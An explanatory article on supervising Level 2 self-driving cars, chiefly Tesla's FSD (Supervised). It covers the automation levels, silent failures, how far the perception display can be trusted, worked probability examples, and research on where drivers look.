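# Supervising a self-driving car: watching the road, the screen and the system's errors

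## What supervised self-driving asks of the driver

In supervised self-driving, a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. The best-known system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), which works on city streets as well as highways. BMW and Ford have hands-free systems for highways. In all of these systems, the person in the driver's seat remains the driver, even if they never touch the wheel during a trip.

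### Who watches the road at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The car industry describes driving automation using six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. They range from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere, in all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who watches the road and who has to act when the system cannot handle a situation.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must respond to a problem | Example |
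|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The human, continuously | The human, with or without a signal from the car | FSD (Supervised) |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, under set conditions | The human, when the car asks | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4, high automation | The car, within a limited area | The car | Waymo's driverless cars |

PAVE (2026), an American group that educates the public about automated vehicles, distributes an SAE chart that defines the driver's role at Level 2: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". At Level 3 the person must drive when the feature requests it, and at Level 4 the feature makes no such request. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

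A level describes how the work of driving is divided between the car and the human, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that covered ten thousand miles without a mistake would still be Level 2, because its maker would still leave the supervision to the driver. Adding alarms does not raise the level either. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes hazard warnings from the scheme because they do not change the driver's role.

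According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Drive Pilot was the only system above Level 2 that American consumers could buy. It is a Level 3 system, and California and Nevada allowed it only on certain roads.

### Tesla's system in late 2026

Tesla has moved towards a plainer name for the system. It first labelled Full Self-Driving "(Beta)" and later replaced that with "(Supervised)", according to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. In October 2026 it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany objected that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American buyers still see the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

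On 21 November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 of its FSD software to a first group of US customers, with wide release planned for December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the system is available in around 20 markets, including Canada, Mexico, Australia and South Korea. Twelve European countries allow it. The Netherlands was the first, in April, and Italy is the most recent. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for a vote on EU-wide approval. A limited version arrived in China on 4 December, and drivers there must keep their hands on the wheel.

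Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised self-driving software for the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes one-off purchases but not free trials (Teslarati, *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on*, 2026). By then Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars (Su, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, Tencent, 2026), or roughly six for every active subscription. In North America, more than three in four new Teslas are now delivered with the software.

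### A trip from the supervisor's seat

Suppose a woman in an American city takes her Model Y to a supermarket across town. The details here follow Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the owner's manual page for software versions before 15.

She enters the destination, holds a button on the touchscreen and taps the brake to confirm. The car shifts into gear and pulls out of its parking space, and a steering-wheel icon on the screen turns from grey to blue. The software sets a maximum speed based on the detected limit and the surrounding traffic, and she can raise or lower it with a scroll button. The car changes lanes without her confirmation. When someone backs out of a driveway on a residential street and stops halfway across the lane, the car slows, then steers around them if there is room.

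The driver can rest her hands in her lap, but she has to keep watching the road. A cabin camera checks where she is looking, and the car warns her if she repeatedly looks away. At a junction she has to judge whether it is safe to go. Tesla instructs drivers never to predict when the system will stop or continue, and concedes that the system's behaviour "may appear inconsistent". At the supermarket the car finds a space and parks. Tesla tells her "You are driving Model Y at all times", even though she may have done nothing with her hands or feet for a quarter of an hour.

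If she did the job properly, she was busy throughout, going round the same five steps:

1. Watch the road, mirrors included, much as she would if she were driving by hand, so that she has her own idea of what ought to happen next.
2. Consult the display, the on-screen picture of the vehicles, people, lanes and signals that the car reports it has perceived. She can skip a glance at the screen and still catch errors, since the car's movements also give away its plans.
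3. Notice a discrepancy, meaning a difference between what she sees on the road and what the car has perceived or plans to do.
4. Decide whether the discrepancy matters. A car that brakes later than she would may be about to hit something, or it may just brake late.
5. Take over. A takeover is the driver's resumption of control by steering, braking or accelerating. In a Tesla, steering or braking switches the system off, as does a press of the scroll button. The accelerator adds speed but is not among the ways to disengage.

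The driver has to complete this sequence between the first sign of an error and the last moment at which she can still prevent a crash. This interval is called the time budget. Supervising is harder than driving in this respect. A person driving by hand who sees a ladder in the lane steers around it, but a supervisor also has to work out whether the car will do so. The surest way to find out is to wait, which uses up the time she would need to act if the car doesn't.

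### Four things that can differ

The comparison in the third step involves four things: the road itself, the driver's view of the road, the car's internal perception (whatever its software has extracted from the cameras) and the display. Any of them can differ from the others. For example, a cyclist on the right-hand side of the road may appear in some of them but not in others.

A windscreen pillar may hide a cyclist from the driver but not from a camera, and she can then learn of him from the display. Or she may see the cyclist when the software has missed him and the screen shows an empty lane. The display is most useful to a supervisor in this second case, provided that she happens to look at it in time.

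The software may also have detected the cyclist even though the screen doesn't show him. Tesla warns that the display may not show everything the system takes into account. A cyclist's absence from the screen is therefore weak evidence that the car has missed him, and a driver who braked every time the screen left something out would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

Finally, even when all four agree, the car can still be about to do the wrong thing. It may have perceived a cyclist correctly but planned to pass him too closely. *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* (Cook) mentions tests in Belgium in which the system attempted illegal passes of cyclists. An accurate drawing of a cyclist does not reveal this kind of error unless the screen also shows the car's intended path.

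Before version 15, the display drew detected objects as computer graphics. Version 15's "Reality View" shows a realistic video of the surroundings, generated by the same network that drives the car, with arrows for planned turns. Although the video looks convincing, Teslarati cautions that it does not perfectly match every sensor detection.

### Why the car may give no warning

Sometimes the car issues a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. When a Tesla can no longer steer itself, a chime sounds, the screen shows "Self-Driving is Aborting", and the driver must take the wheel immediately. The division of labour between car and driver depends on these requests at Level 3, but at Level 2 they are a supplement, and the driver must also be ready for errors that occur without one.

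A silent failure is an error by the driving system that comes with no warning to the driver. Some silent failures are planning errors, like the close pass above. Others occur because software can only trigger an alarm from something it has computed, such as an object in the planned path, a blocked camera or a low confidence score. If a grey trailer across the road leaves no trace in the car's internal perception, the internal state is the same as it would be on an empty road. Any alarm rule, however strict, that correctly stays silent on an empty road will then also stay silent for the trailer.

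A second source of information that fails differently can help, such as another type of sensor or a check on whether the cameras can see at all. That check can also fail. Land Line reports that in crashes US regulators were examining in 2026, Tesla's software had not detected poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact. In several of these crashes, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Many misses are only partial, with an object flickering in and out of detection, and in those cases a well-designed alarm has some signal to use.

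The absence of a warning is therefore poor evidence that the car is driving safely. The driver also has to pay attention in places that look easy. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists construction zones, debris and narrow roads with oncoming cars among the situations that may need intervention, and adds that the car can suddenly swerve "even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward".

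### Two observers, and Bainbridge's objection

The usual argument for supervised self-driving is that the car and the driver catch each other's errors. The car's cameras cover every side continuously, so it will brake for a pedestrian whom a daydreaming driver would have hit. The driver understands odd scenes, such as a policeman waving traffic through a red light or a plank sticking out of a van. A crash that either could have prevented then happens only if both fail at the same time.

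An attentive driver could make a self-driving car that is unsafe on its own fairly safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one such error in 100. Uncorrected errors would then occur once every 100,000 miles.

The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the driver is no more likely to fail when the car does. But fog and low sun make it harder for both cameras and people to see. If half of the car's errors happen in such conditions, and the driver misses one in five of those, the driver's overall miss rate rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10.

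The driver must also be watching. If she is inattentive for a tenth of the trip and catches nothing in that time, the miss rate is again about 1 in 10, however alert she is otherwise. While the car can make up for her lapses by continuing to drive, she has to complete all five steps in time to make up for its lapses. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on these systems, treats complacency as inevitable once the systems become good, and therefore recommends that cars actively manage the driver's attention rather than merely check it.

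Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the first full statement of this worry in "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft. She observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave that operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The remaining duties tend to be monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

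Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a system and to take over from it. People are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use, yet operators have to step in when conditions are abnormal and require more skill than usual. Taking over also requires a sense of what the process is currently doing, and she noted that plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. The more rarely a system needs help, the more training its operators may need, because they no longer learn on the job.

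Supervising a self-driving car is easier than supervising an industrial plant in some ways and harder in others. A driver sees the road directly, while a plant operator sees the process mostly through instruments, and most drivers have years of practice at manual driving. But a driver may have seconts to respond where a plant operator has minutes, and drivers get no formal training as supervisors. Tesla recommends practising disengagement somewhere without other road users.

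One reply to Bainbridge is that a good enough machine makes the supervisor's failings matter less. Tesla claims that version 15 improves the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold, though *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that the company has not defined the term or given the baseline. If the claim is true, the car in the invented example now errs once in 25,000 miles. If the driver had been missing 1 error in 10, she could stop watching altogether and fewer errors would go uncaught than before. If she had been missing only 1 in 100, four times as many would go uncaught. The effect of better software therefore depends heavily on how attentive drivers are to begin with, and on how quickly their attention falls away as errors become rarer. Phil Duan, who helps lead Tesla's self-driving work, says that the improvement is hardly noticeable on a single trip and takes millions of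 miles to see. No individual driver covers that distance, so she cannot judge from her own experience how much watching the car still needs.

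## Reading the car's display of what it perceives

Tesla's display does not show exactly what the car has perceived, partly because it leaves things out and partly because the picture and the steering are different outputs of the software. A driver therefore can't rely on comparing the screen with the road to catch the car's mistakes before it acts on them.

### What the display shows

In the Model S and Model X, the drawing appears on a separate screen behind the steering wheel. In the Model 3 and Model Y, it occupies the driver's side of the central touchscreen, as InsideEVs described when Tesla released a more detailed version of the view in 2021. In current Model 3 software, the driver can also swipe the drawing across to fill the whole touchscreen, according to Tesla's manual.

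The screen shows the driver's own car in the middle, with the roadway, vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists around it, according to Tesla. J.D. Power's *What is Tesla Full Self-Driving?* also lists upcoming traffic lights, stop signs and road markings, with an estimated distance to the stopping point. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* adds bins, traffic cones, poles and speed bumps. Since 2022, the vehicles on the screen have had working brake lights and turn signals, and doors that open when the real ones do, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla may release more detailed vehicle visualizations soon*. Coloured lines show how close nearby objects are, from white for the farthest to red for those that need immediate attention.

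Some elements of the display show what the car is about to do. Tesla's 2025 manual for the Model X describes a blue line that "represents your driving path". Later manuals describe blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic, and the Model S announces highway lane changes with a message. The drawing also highlights the objects that the system is "actively controlling for". A highlight is more useful to a supervisor than a plain drawing because it suggests that the object is affecting how the car drives.

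Tesla's *Car Status* warns that the touchscreen may not show some vehicles, and that drivers should never rely on it to check a blind spot. The manual also doesn't describe any marking for uncertain detections, so a pedestrian the software has barely detected presumably looks as solid as one it has tracked for ten seconds.

GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free system for mapped highways, relies mainly on a much simpler display, a light bar in the rim of the steering wheel. The bar glows green while the system steers and blue while the driver does. It flashes green when she has looked away for too long and red when she must take over at once. The bar doesn't show whether the car has seen a motorcycle, so she can't mistake it for proof that the car has. Tesla provides similar status information through the steering-wheel icon and, since version 14.1, through a blue glow under the drawn car while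 FSD is driving, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla improves FSD v14 driving visualizations to indicate Autopilot in use* (2025).

### Where the picture comes from

Many self-driving systems are modular. One part of the software turns camera images into a list of objects, another predicts how those objects will move, and another plans a path around them. A display that draws this list shows the planner's input, so the planned path won't account for a cyclist who is missing from the screen.

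Tesla used to build its software this way but has since switched to an "end-to-end" design, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's approach this way, as does Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy says the car "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. He estimates that 30 seconds of driving gives the network about two billion tokens (small units of data), which it has to reduce to roughly two, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

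The two numbers that steer the car don't contain enough information to draw a street, so the drawing on the screen must come from something else.

One possible source for the driver's display is a set of extra outputs from the same network. Engineers can prompt the network for three-dimensional shapes, traffic lights, road boundaries or an explanation in plain language. Elluswamy calls these outputs "auxiliary" and says they help with training and debugging, but only the control actions matter in the car. Engineers can detach some of them when the network runs on the road, according to Elluswamy (2026) in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Elluswamy again described vehicle and traffic-light detection as a way of inspecting the system. None of the three talks explains what feeds the display, and Tesla does not appear to have published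 this for versions before 15.

If the drawing does come from an extra output of the driving network, it shares much of its processing with the steering. When that shared processing doesn't register a cyclist, he won't appear in the drawing and the steering won't account for him, so an omission is a fairly serious sign. It isn't conclusive, because the software may lose him only in the last steps that produce the picture and still steer around him.

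If a separate network draws the display, an object missing from the screen is a much weaker clue to how the car will drive. Both networks use the same cameras, so fog or dirt can make both fail, but otherwise each makes its own mistakes. Whether or not the networks are separate, the car can give too little weight to a cyclist when it steers, even if the screen shows the cyclist correctly.

Version 15's Reality View answers part of this question, because the driving network generates the video. But the video and the steering command are different outputs, and generated video can leave things out. In his February 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed a replay generated by another Tesla network, which the company uses to test its driving software. The replay reproduced a pedestrian and a dog but left out a stop sign. The omission didn't matter for that test, which was about the pedestrian, but it could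 matter a great deal on a driver's screen.

### Six types of discrepancy

A supervisor who compares the screen with the road can find several kinds of discrepancy, and they deserve different amounts of concern.

- Missing object: a motorcycle is riding in the next lane, but the screen shows the lane empty. Sometimes the display simply has no graphic for the object. Tesla's cars reacted to speed bumps for several test versions before the screen showed any, as Not a Tesla App notes.
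- Object that is not there: the screen shows a pedestrian on an empty kerb because the software has mistaken a signpost for one. This is harmless unless the car brakes hard with a lorry close behind.
- Wrong class: the software detects something but misidentifies it. Freight wagons have appeared as a row of semi-trucks, according to Ali, in *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*, and mailboxes sometimes appear as traffic cones. The mistake matters if it changes what the car expects to happen. A line of trucks may stop to leave a gap, but a train won't.
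- Wrong position: the screen shows a parked car half a metre further from the lane than it really is. If a two-metre-wide car is two centimetres wide on the screen, the error is five millimetres, too small to notice at a glance. Tesla's engineers can pause a reconstruction and rotate it to find such errors, but a driver has no such opportunity.
- Wrong signal state: the light is red and the screen shows green, a fault alleged in some of the complaints behind NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).
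- Correct perception with a conflicting planned path: the screen shows a parked car in the right place and a path that runs into it. Knightshade, a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, described this in an early test version and guessed that separate networks produced the drawing and the path. An end-to-end network with several outputs could produce the same mismatch.

The last type is the easiest to interpret. When the path on the screen runs through a parked car, the driver has a reason to act, regardless of which network produced the path. With the other types, she can't tell whether the car will drive badly or is only displaying the scene badly.

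### When the display and the driving disagree

| | The car drives correctly | The car drives wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Display right | The usual case. It is only weak evidence about how the car will handle the next junction. | Probably a planning error. The drawn objects look reassuring, and only the planned path or the car's movement reveals the problem. |
| Display wrong | A fault in the drawing alone. The driver need not intervene, though she rarely knows that at the time. | Possibly an error of perception. The screen offers a clue, if she looks in time. |

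The driver can compare the screen with the road straight away, but she usually can't tell whether the car is driving correctly until it brakes, turns or fails to do so. The display is useful as an alarm only to the extent that a wrong picture predicts wrong driving.

### How much an omission tells the driver

Tesla publishes no figures on how often omissions accompany driving errors, so the numbers in this example are invented. An "encounter" is any time the car meets an object that matters to its driving, such as a cyclist ahead or a car pulling out. The example assumes that the display omits the object in 1 of 200 encounters, that the car mishandles 1 in 10,000, and that half of the mishandled encounters come with an omission on the screen. A million encounters then divide up as follows.

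| | Handled correctly | Mishandled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the screen | 994,950 | 50 | 995,000 |
| Object omitted | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,000 omissions, 50 (1%) accompany a real error. A driver who took over at every omission would do so unnecessarily 99 times out of 100. She would also miss half of the errors, because the other 50 occur while the object is on the screen.

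An omission is still useful evidence. The chance of an error is 0.01% across all encounters, and an omission raises it a hundredfold, to 1%. That is enough to justify looking harder at the road and covering the brake, but not braking hard.

The result depends heavily on where the picture comes from. If a separate network drew the scene and its omissions were unrelated to driving errors, only 1 in 200 of the mishandled encounters would come with an omission. The chance of an error after an omission would then be 0.01%, the same as for any other encounter, so an omission would not help the driver predict an error. The 50% in the example is based on the assumption that errors in the picture and in the driving often occur together.

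As driving software improves, an object missing from the display can become a less reliable warning of a driving error. Suppose driving errors became 25 times rarer, as Tesla claims for version 15, while the display omitted objects as often as before. A million encounters would then include four errors, two of them with an omission, and only 1 omission in 2,500 would signal a real error. Fewer harmless omissions would make the warning more reliable. If Tesla cut the omissions in the original example from 5,000 to 500 but kept the 50 that accompanied errors, 1 in 10 would signal a real error.

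### How drivers learn to ignore it

With the original numbers, a driver who has 200 encounters a day and manages to check the screen at each would see about one omission a day. An omission would accompany a real error only about once every 100 days. She would therefore check for more than three months and find nothing wrong, glancing away from the road each time. She probably wouldn't keep checking. People respond less, or more slowly, to an alarm that is usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

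The driver also learns little from her own interventions. If she brakes when a cyclist is missing from the screen, she never finds out whether the car would have braked by itself. If she waits, the car usually brakes. She concludes, correctly, that omissions rarely matter, which leaves her unprepared for the time when the car doesn't brake.

The opposite mistake is to trust the display because it is nearly always right. In the example, it shows the relevant object 199 times out of 200, and a driver may come to take a drawn object as confirmation that the car will avoid it. This is a form of over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its performance warrants and so checking it too little. In the 50 errors where the display drew the object correctly, a driver who did this would have been better off not looking at the screen.

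### When the display is worth consulting

The display is most useful for things that change slowly or that the driver can't see by looking at the road, such as whether the system is on. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering is in immediate danger, and she can check the blue icon in a fraction of a second. The detected speed limit is also worth checking after a change of road. If the screen shows 60 where the signs show 30, she can correct the speed before it causes trouble.

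The planned path helps for a different reason, since it can show a wrong turn before the car starts to make it. If an arrow points left when the route goes straight on, she can check it against her own expectation without knowing how the software drew it.

Whether a driver should check the display also depends on how much time she has. At 30 mph, she will reach a red light 150 metres away in about 11 seconds, which is enough time to check the screen and still brake gently. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, she has a second and a half and should not look at the display.

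An object on the screen is also more informative than an empty space. If the display shows a car in the driver's blind spot, she has good reason to delay a lane change, but a lane that looks empty on the screen may still have a car in it. Tesla is not entirely consistent about this. Its manual tells owners to use their mirrors and look over their shoulder, but *Article 39*, Tesla's page of evidence for European approval, counts a look at the screen as a safety check, alongside looks at the mirrors and side window. The page reports that over 90% of drivers in Tesla's engineering cars made at least one safety check before a lane change, and that figure includes any driver who looked only at the screen.

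Several omissions at once deserve more attention than a single one. If omissions in the invented example were independent, two given objects would both be missing only once in 40,000 times. When half the traffic disappears from the screen, a shared cause such as glare or a dirty camera is much more likely than coincidence, and the driver should take over until she has found the cause.

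## Dividing attention between the road and the screen

Checking the display means looking away from the road. At 108 km/h, a driver who looks at the touchscreen for one second travels 30 metres while seeing the road only in her peripheral vision. She may still notice a lorry's brake lights straight ahead, but she could easily miss a pedestrian or a stationary car.

### What a look at the screen costs

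*Gaze-contingent interfaces* (Addi, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a mock-up Mercedes cabin. The central screen was 78.6 cm in front of the driver and 29.3 cm to the right of the instrument cluster (the panel behind the steering wheel), or about 20 degrees to the side. A driver's eyes cover this angle in under a tenth of a second, but refocusing from the distant road to something less than a metre away typically takes a few tenths, and longer for many people past their mid-forties. A one-second look may therefore give the driver only about half a second of clear reading, and she has to refocus again when looking back at the road.

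When a supervisor looks up from the screen, the traffic has moved and she has to work out where the cars around her are now. *How task demands influence driver behaviour*, a study of Level 3 driving, reports that participants' situation awareness (perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what comes next) improved with more time before a takeover. It levelled off at 5–7 seconds in a side lane and 7–9 seconds in the centre lane, the more complex scene. Level 3 drivers may not have been watching the road at all, so a supervisor who glances away for a second should recover much faster, though she too will probably need longer in a busier scene.

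Comparing the screen with the road also takes memory, because she never sees the two together. People can hold roughly four objects in visual memory at once, and a city junction easily contains ten. She also sees the road from the driver's seat, while the screen shows it from above and behind the car. She can manage the comparison if she first picks one object on the road, such as the cyclist on the right, and then checks whether he is on the screen. If she checks for everything at once, she will probably notice only a large omission.

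### How often a look catches a discrepancy

Suppose that a discrepancy stays visible on the screen for T seconds, and that the driver looks at the screen at random moments, on average once every I seconds. The chance that at least one look falls within those T seconds is

1 − exp(−T/I)

To see why, we can divide the T seconds into short slices of d seconds each. The chance that she doesn't look during a given slice is about 1 − d/I. Multiplying these chances across all T/d slices gives the chance that she never looks, which approaches exp(−T/I) as the slices get shorter.

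A driver who looks at the screen every 20 seconds has about an 18% chance of catching a discrepancy that lasts four seconds. Looking more often raises that chance but leaves less time to watch the road. The last column of this table assumes that each look lasts one second.

| Average time between looks | Chance of a look in time, random looks | Chance of a look in time, evenly spaced looks | Share of time looking away |
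|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 40% | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 55% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 seconds | 63% | 100% | 25% |

Evenly spaced looks do better because random ones sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. But a driver who looked at the screen every four seconds would spend a quarter of the trip looking at it. With random looks, she would need one every 1.7 seconds on average to reach 90%, and would spend more time looking at the screen than at the road.

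Even 18% is too high an estimate for a dangerous error. If the driver needs the last two of the four seconds to take over, only a look in the first two seconds helps, and the chance falls to about 10%. In the earlier invented example, half of the driving errors came with no omission on the screen, which would lower the chance to about 5%. It would be lower still if she sometimes looked at the screen without noticing the omission.

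Real drivers don't look at the screen at random. A driver may check it because the car has just slowed for no obvious reason, and such a look is far more likely to coincide with an error than a random one. But by then the car's movement has already alerted her.

By the same formula, a driver is much more likely to look at the screen during a problem that lasts longer. If the car misreads a speed limit and shows the wrong one for a minute, a driver who looks at the screen every 20 seconds on average has a 95% chance of looking during that minute.

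How late a driver sees hazards depends heavily on how long each look at the screen lasts. If she looks at the screen for one second every 20 seconds, 1 hazard in 20 appears while she is looking at it, and she sees that hazard half a second late on average. Averaged over all hazards, the delay is 0.025 seconds. With three-second looks at the same interval, the average delay is nine times as long, because a hazard is three times as likely to appear during a look and then goes unseen for three times as long on average. One three-second look therefore causes three times as much delay, on average, as three one-second looks, although the total time away from the road is the same.

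### Where drivers look when the car is driving

Much of the evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers record people's ordinary trips on public roads. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions on which highway drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, when there was no emergency. While Autopilot was on, the drivers' most frequent and longest glances away from the road were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds. Drivers made driving-related glances away from the road less often than when driving manually, and they didn't compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

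*Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* compares the 22% with 8–11% in two earlier studies of other cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The comparison is rough because the cars and drivers differed.

For *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. Drivers looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more often immediately after switching it on, a change too quick for boredom to explain. The proportion of hands-free driving also rose by 32%.

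Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, also found that drivers spent more time looking away when automation was on than when it was available but switched off. However, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) report in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* that Noble's team found no significant difference in the average length of a look away. If so, the extra time came mostly from looking away more often, which is less dangerous than taking longer looks away.

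In their own data, Ebel and colleagues found that drivers' average look at the touchscreen was 20% longer with adaptive cruise control and lane centring (Level 2) than in manual driving. The odds that a driver looked for more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. If 1 in 10 manual sequences contained such a look, for example, nearly 3 in 10 Level 2 sequences would. The data covered 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes test cars, with a camera behind the steering wheel tracking the driver's gaze. Only 714 of the sequences came from Level 2 driving, and the drivers were Mercedes test personnel and employees. They were also operating the screen rather than checking what the car had perceived.

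Attention can drift to things outside the car as well. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) had 27 volunteers drive a simulator for about ten minutes by hand and ten with automation. With automation on, the volunteers were more likely to look at roadside billboards and to recognize the logos in a surprise test afterwards. The simulated highway was straight, with no vehicle ahead, so there was little else to look at. Eddine and colleagues also cite a study by Morando's group in which drivers watched the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% with automation, so the time they spent looking elsewhere rose by half.

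More recent data show the same pattern. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four naturalistic datasets and found that drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was active than when it was available but off. Drivers without Level 2 experience also took longer than experienced users to do tasks on the centre of the dashboard or the instrument panel. New supervisors may therefore spend longer on each screen task when they know least about the system's errors.

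Automation may not cause all of the extra looking. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and some may do so because they want to send a message. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, is working with Virginia Tech to find out how often this happens, using data from more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars.

However, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment in which drivers had a higher workload under Level 2 than in manual driving. Workload was measured with a detection response task, in which people respond to a simple signal while driving. The Foundation suggests that the drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings under Level 2. People who know they are in an experiment may supervise more carefully than they would on a commute, but the result at least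 suggests that drivers can do the job when they try.

### Separating the display from other distractions

Most of these studies can't distinguish a driver checking whether the screen has missed a cyclist from one choosing music. Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds* quotes the Morando paper as saying that looks down and to the centre "were presumably non-driving related". That is a fair assumption for a Model S, which shows its drawing of the traffic behind the steering wheel, but less so for a Model 3, which shows it on the central touchscreen with everything else.

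*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) comes closest to measuring how often drivers look at Tesla's drawing. Ten people commuted in a Model S for a week, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. They spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel, which shows both the drawing and the speed. If every look at the panel had lasted a second and gone to the drawing, they would have looked at it about every eight seconds and had a 40% chance of looking during a four-second discrepancy. The true chance must have been lower, since some of those looks were surely for the speed.

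How researchers classify a look can change their results. *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (2024), a Virginia Tech study of roads with junctions, uses two definitions of looking at the road. The first counts only looks straight ahead. The second also counts looks elsewhere that serve the driving, such as mirror checks, which the first treats as inattention.

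Two newer studies use finer categories. *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (2025) separates looks at a traffic-information display from those at the dashboard, mirror, roadside and road ahead, and measures both the share of time spent looking at the display and the length of each look. The same method would suit a study of Tesla's drawing. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, separates the speedometer, the central mirror and a tablet. Participants looked at the speedometer less often and the tablet more often under automation than in manual driving. They looked at the tablet most while control was passing between them and the car.

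Tesla has published gaze data for FSD (Supervised) itself, and draws the opposite conclusion from most independent research. The data cover 28,307 lane changes by Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe, 16,013 with FSD and 12,294 by hand. In the five seconds before moving right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD made at least one safety check, compared with 81.4% of those driving by hand. Before moving left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%.

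Tesla takes this as evidence that supervising improves awareness. But Tesla counts glances at the screen as safety checks, and these could account for part of the gap, since a driver has more reason to look there when the car decides when to change lanes. They probably don't account for all of it, because Tesla also reports similar or greater use of the rear-view mirror. The drivers were also trained, which is a larger problem for Tesla's claim. Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results, but people have good reason to behave well on those drives.

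### When to look, and where to put the information

The best rule for catching sudden errors is to watch the road first and check the screen only when nothing ahead needs attention. A driver watching the road can see a mistake even if the screen doesn't show it, and she doesn't need to refocus before she acts. But she has to judge when the road is calm enough to look away, and something that needs her attention can appear within a second.

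A brief look at the screen every 20 or 30 seconds, like a pilot's scan of the instruments, is usually enough for information that changes slowly, such as the detected speed limit. But a fixed rhythm takes no account of traffic, so the driver should keep watching the road and skip a check when it is busy, for example as she reaches a junction.

Carmakers can also reduce the need to look away from the road. Ford shows the status of BlueCruise, its hands-free highway system, in the instrument cluster, which turns blue and displays a text message when the system is active. GM puts a light bar in the rim of the steering wheel, closer to the driver's view of the road. Drivers can notice a colour or a flash from either signal in their peripheral vision without reading anything, but they have to look directly at a screen to work out whether a small grey shape is a cyclist.

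Addi had sixteen Mercedes employees do memory and arithmetic tasks on the central screen and touch the steering wheel whenever a hands-on-wheel warning appeared. They noticed the warning 79.3% sooner when it appeared on whichever screen they were looking at than when it always appeared in the instrument cluster. Their performance on the tasks seemed to suffer, which Addi attributes to having to remember the task while dealing with the warning. The experiment supports putting a warning where a distracted driver is looking. It didn't test how a warning affects someone who is busy watching traffic, because participants didn't have to watch the film of highway traffic that played in front of them.

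A head-up display projects information onto the windscreen, where an attentive supervisor is already looking. This shortens the eye movement, but a driver reading the projection may still overlook what is behind it. Another solution, usually unavailable to private drivers, is to have a second person monitor the screen. Uber did this in its self-driving test cars until it removed the second operator, some months before its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

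### Signs of badly divided attention

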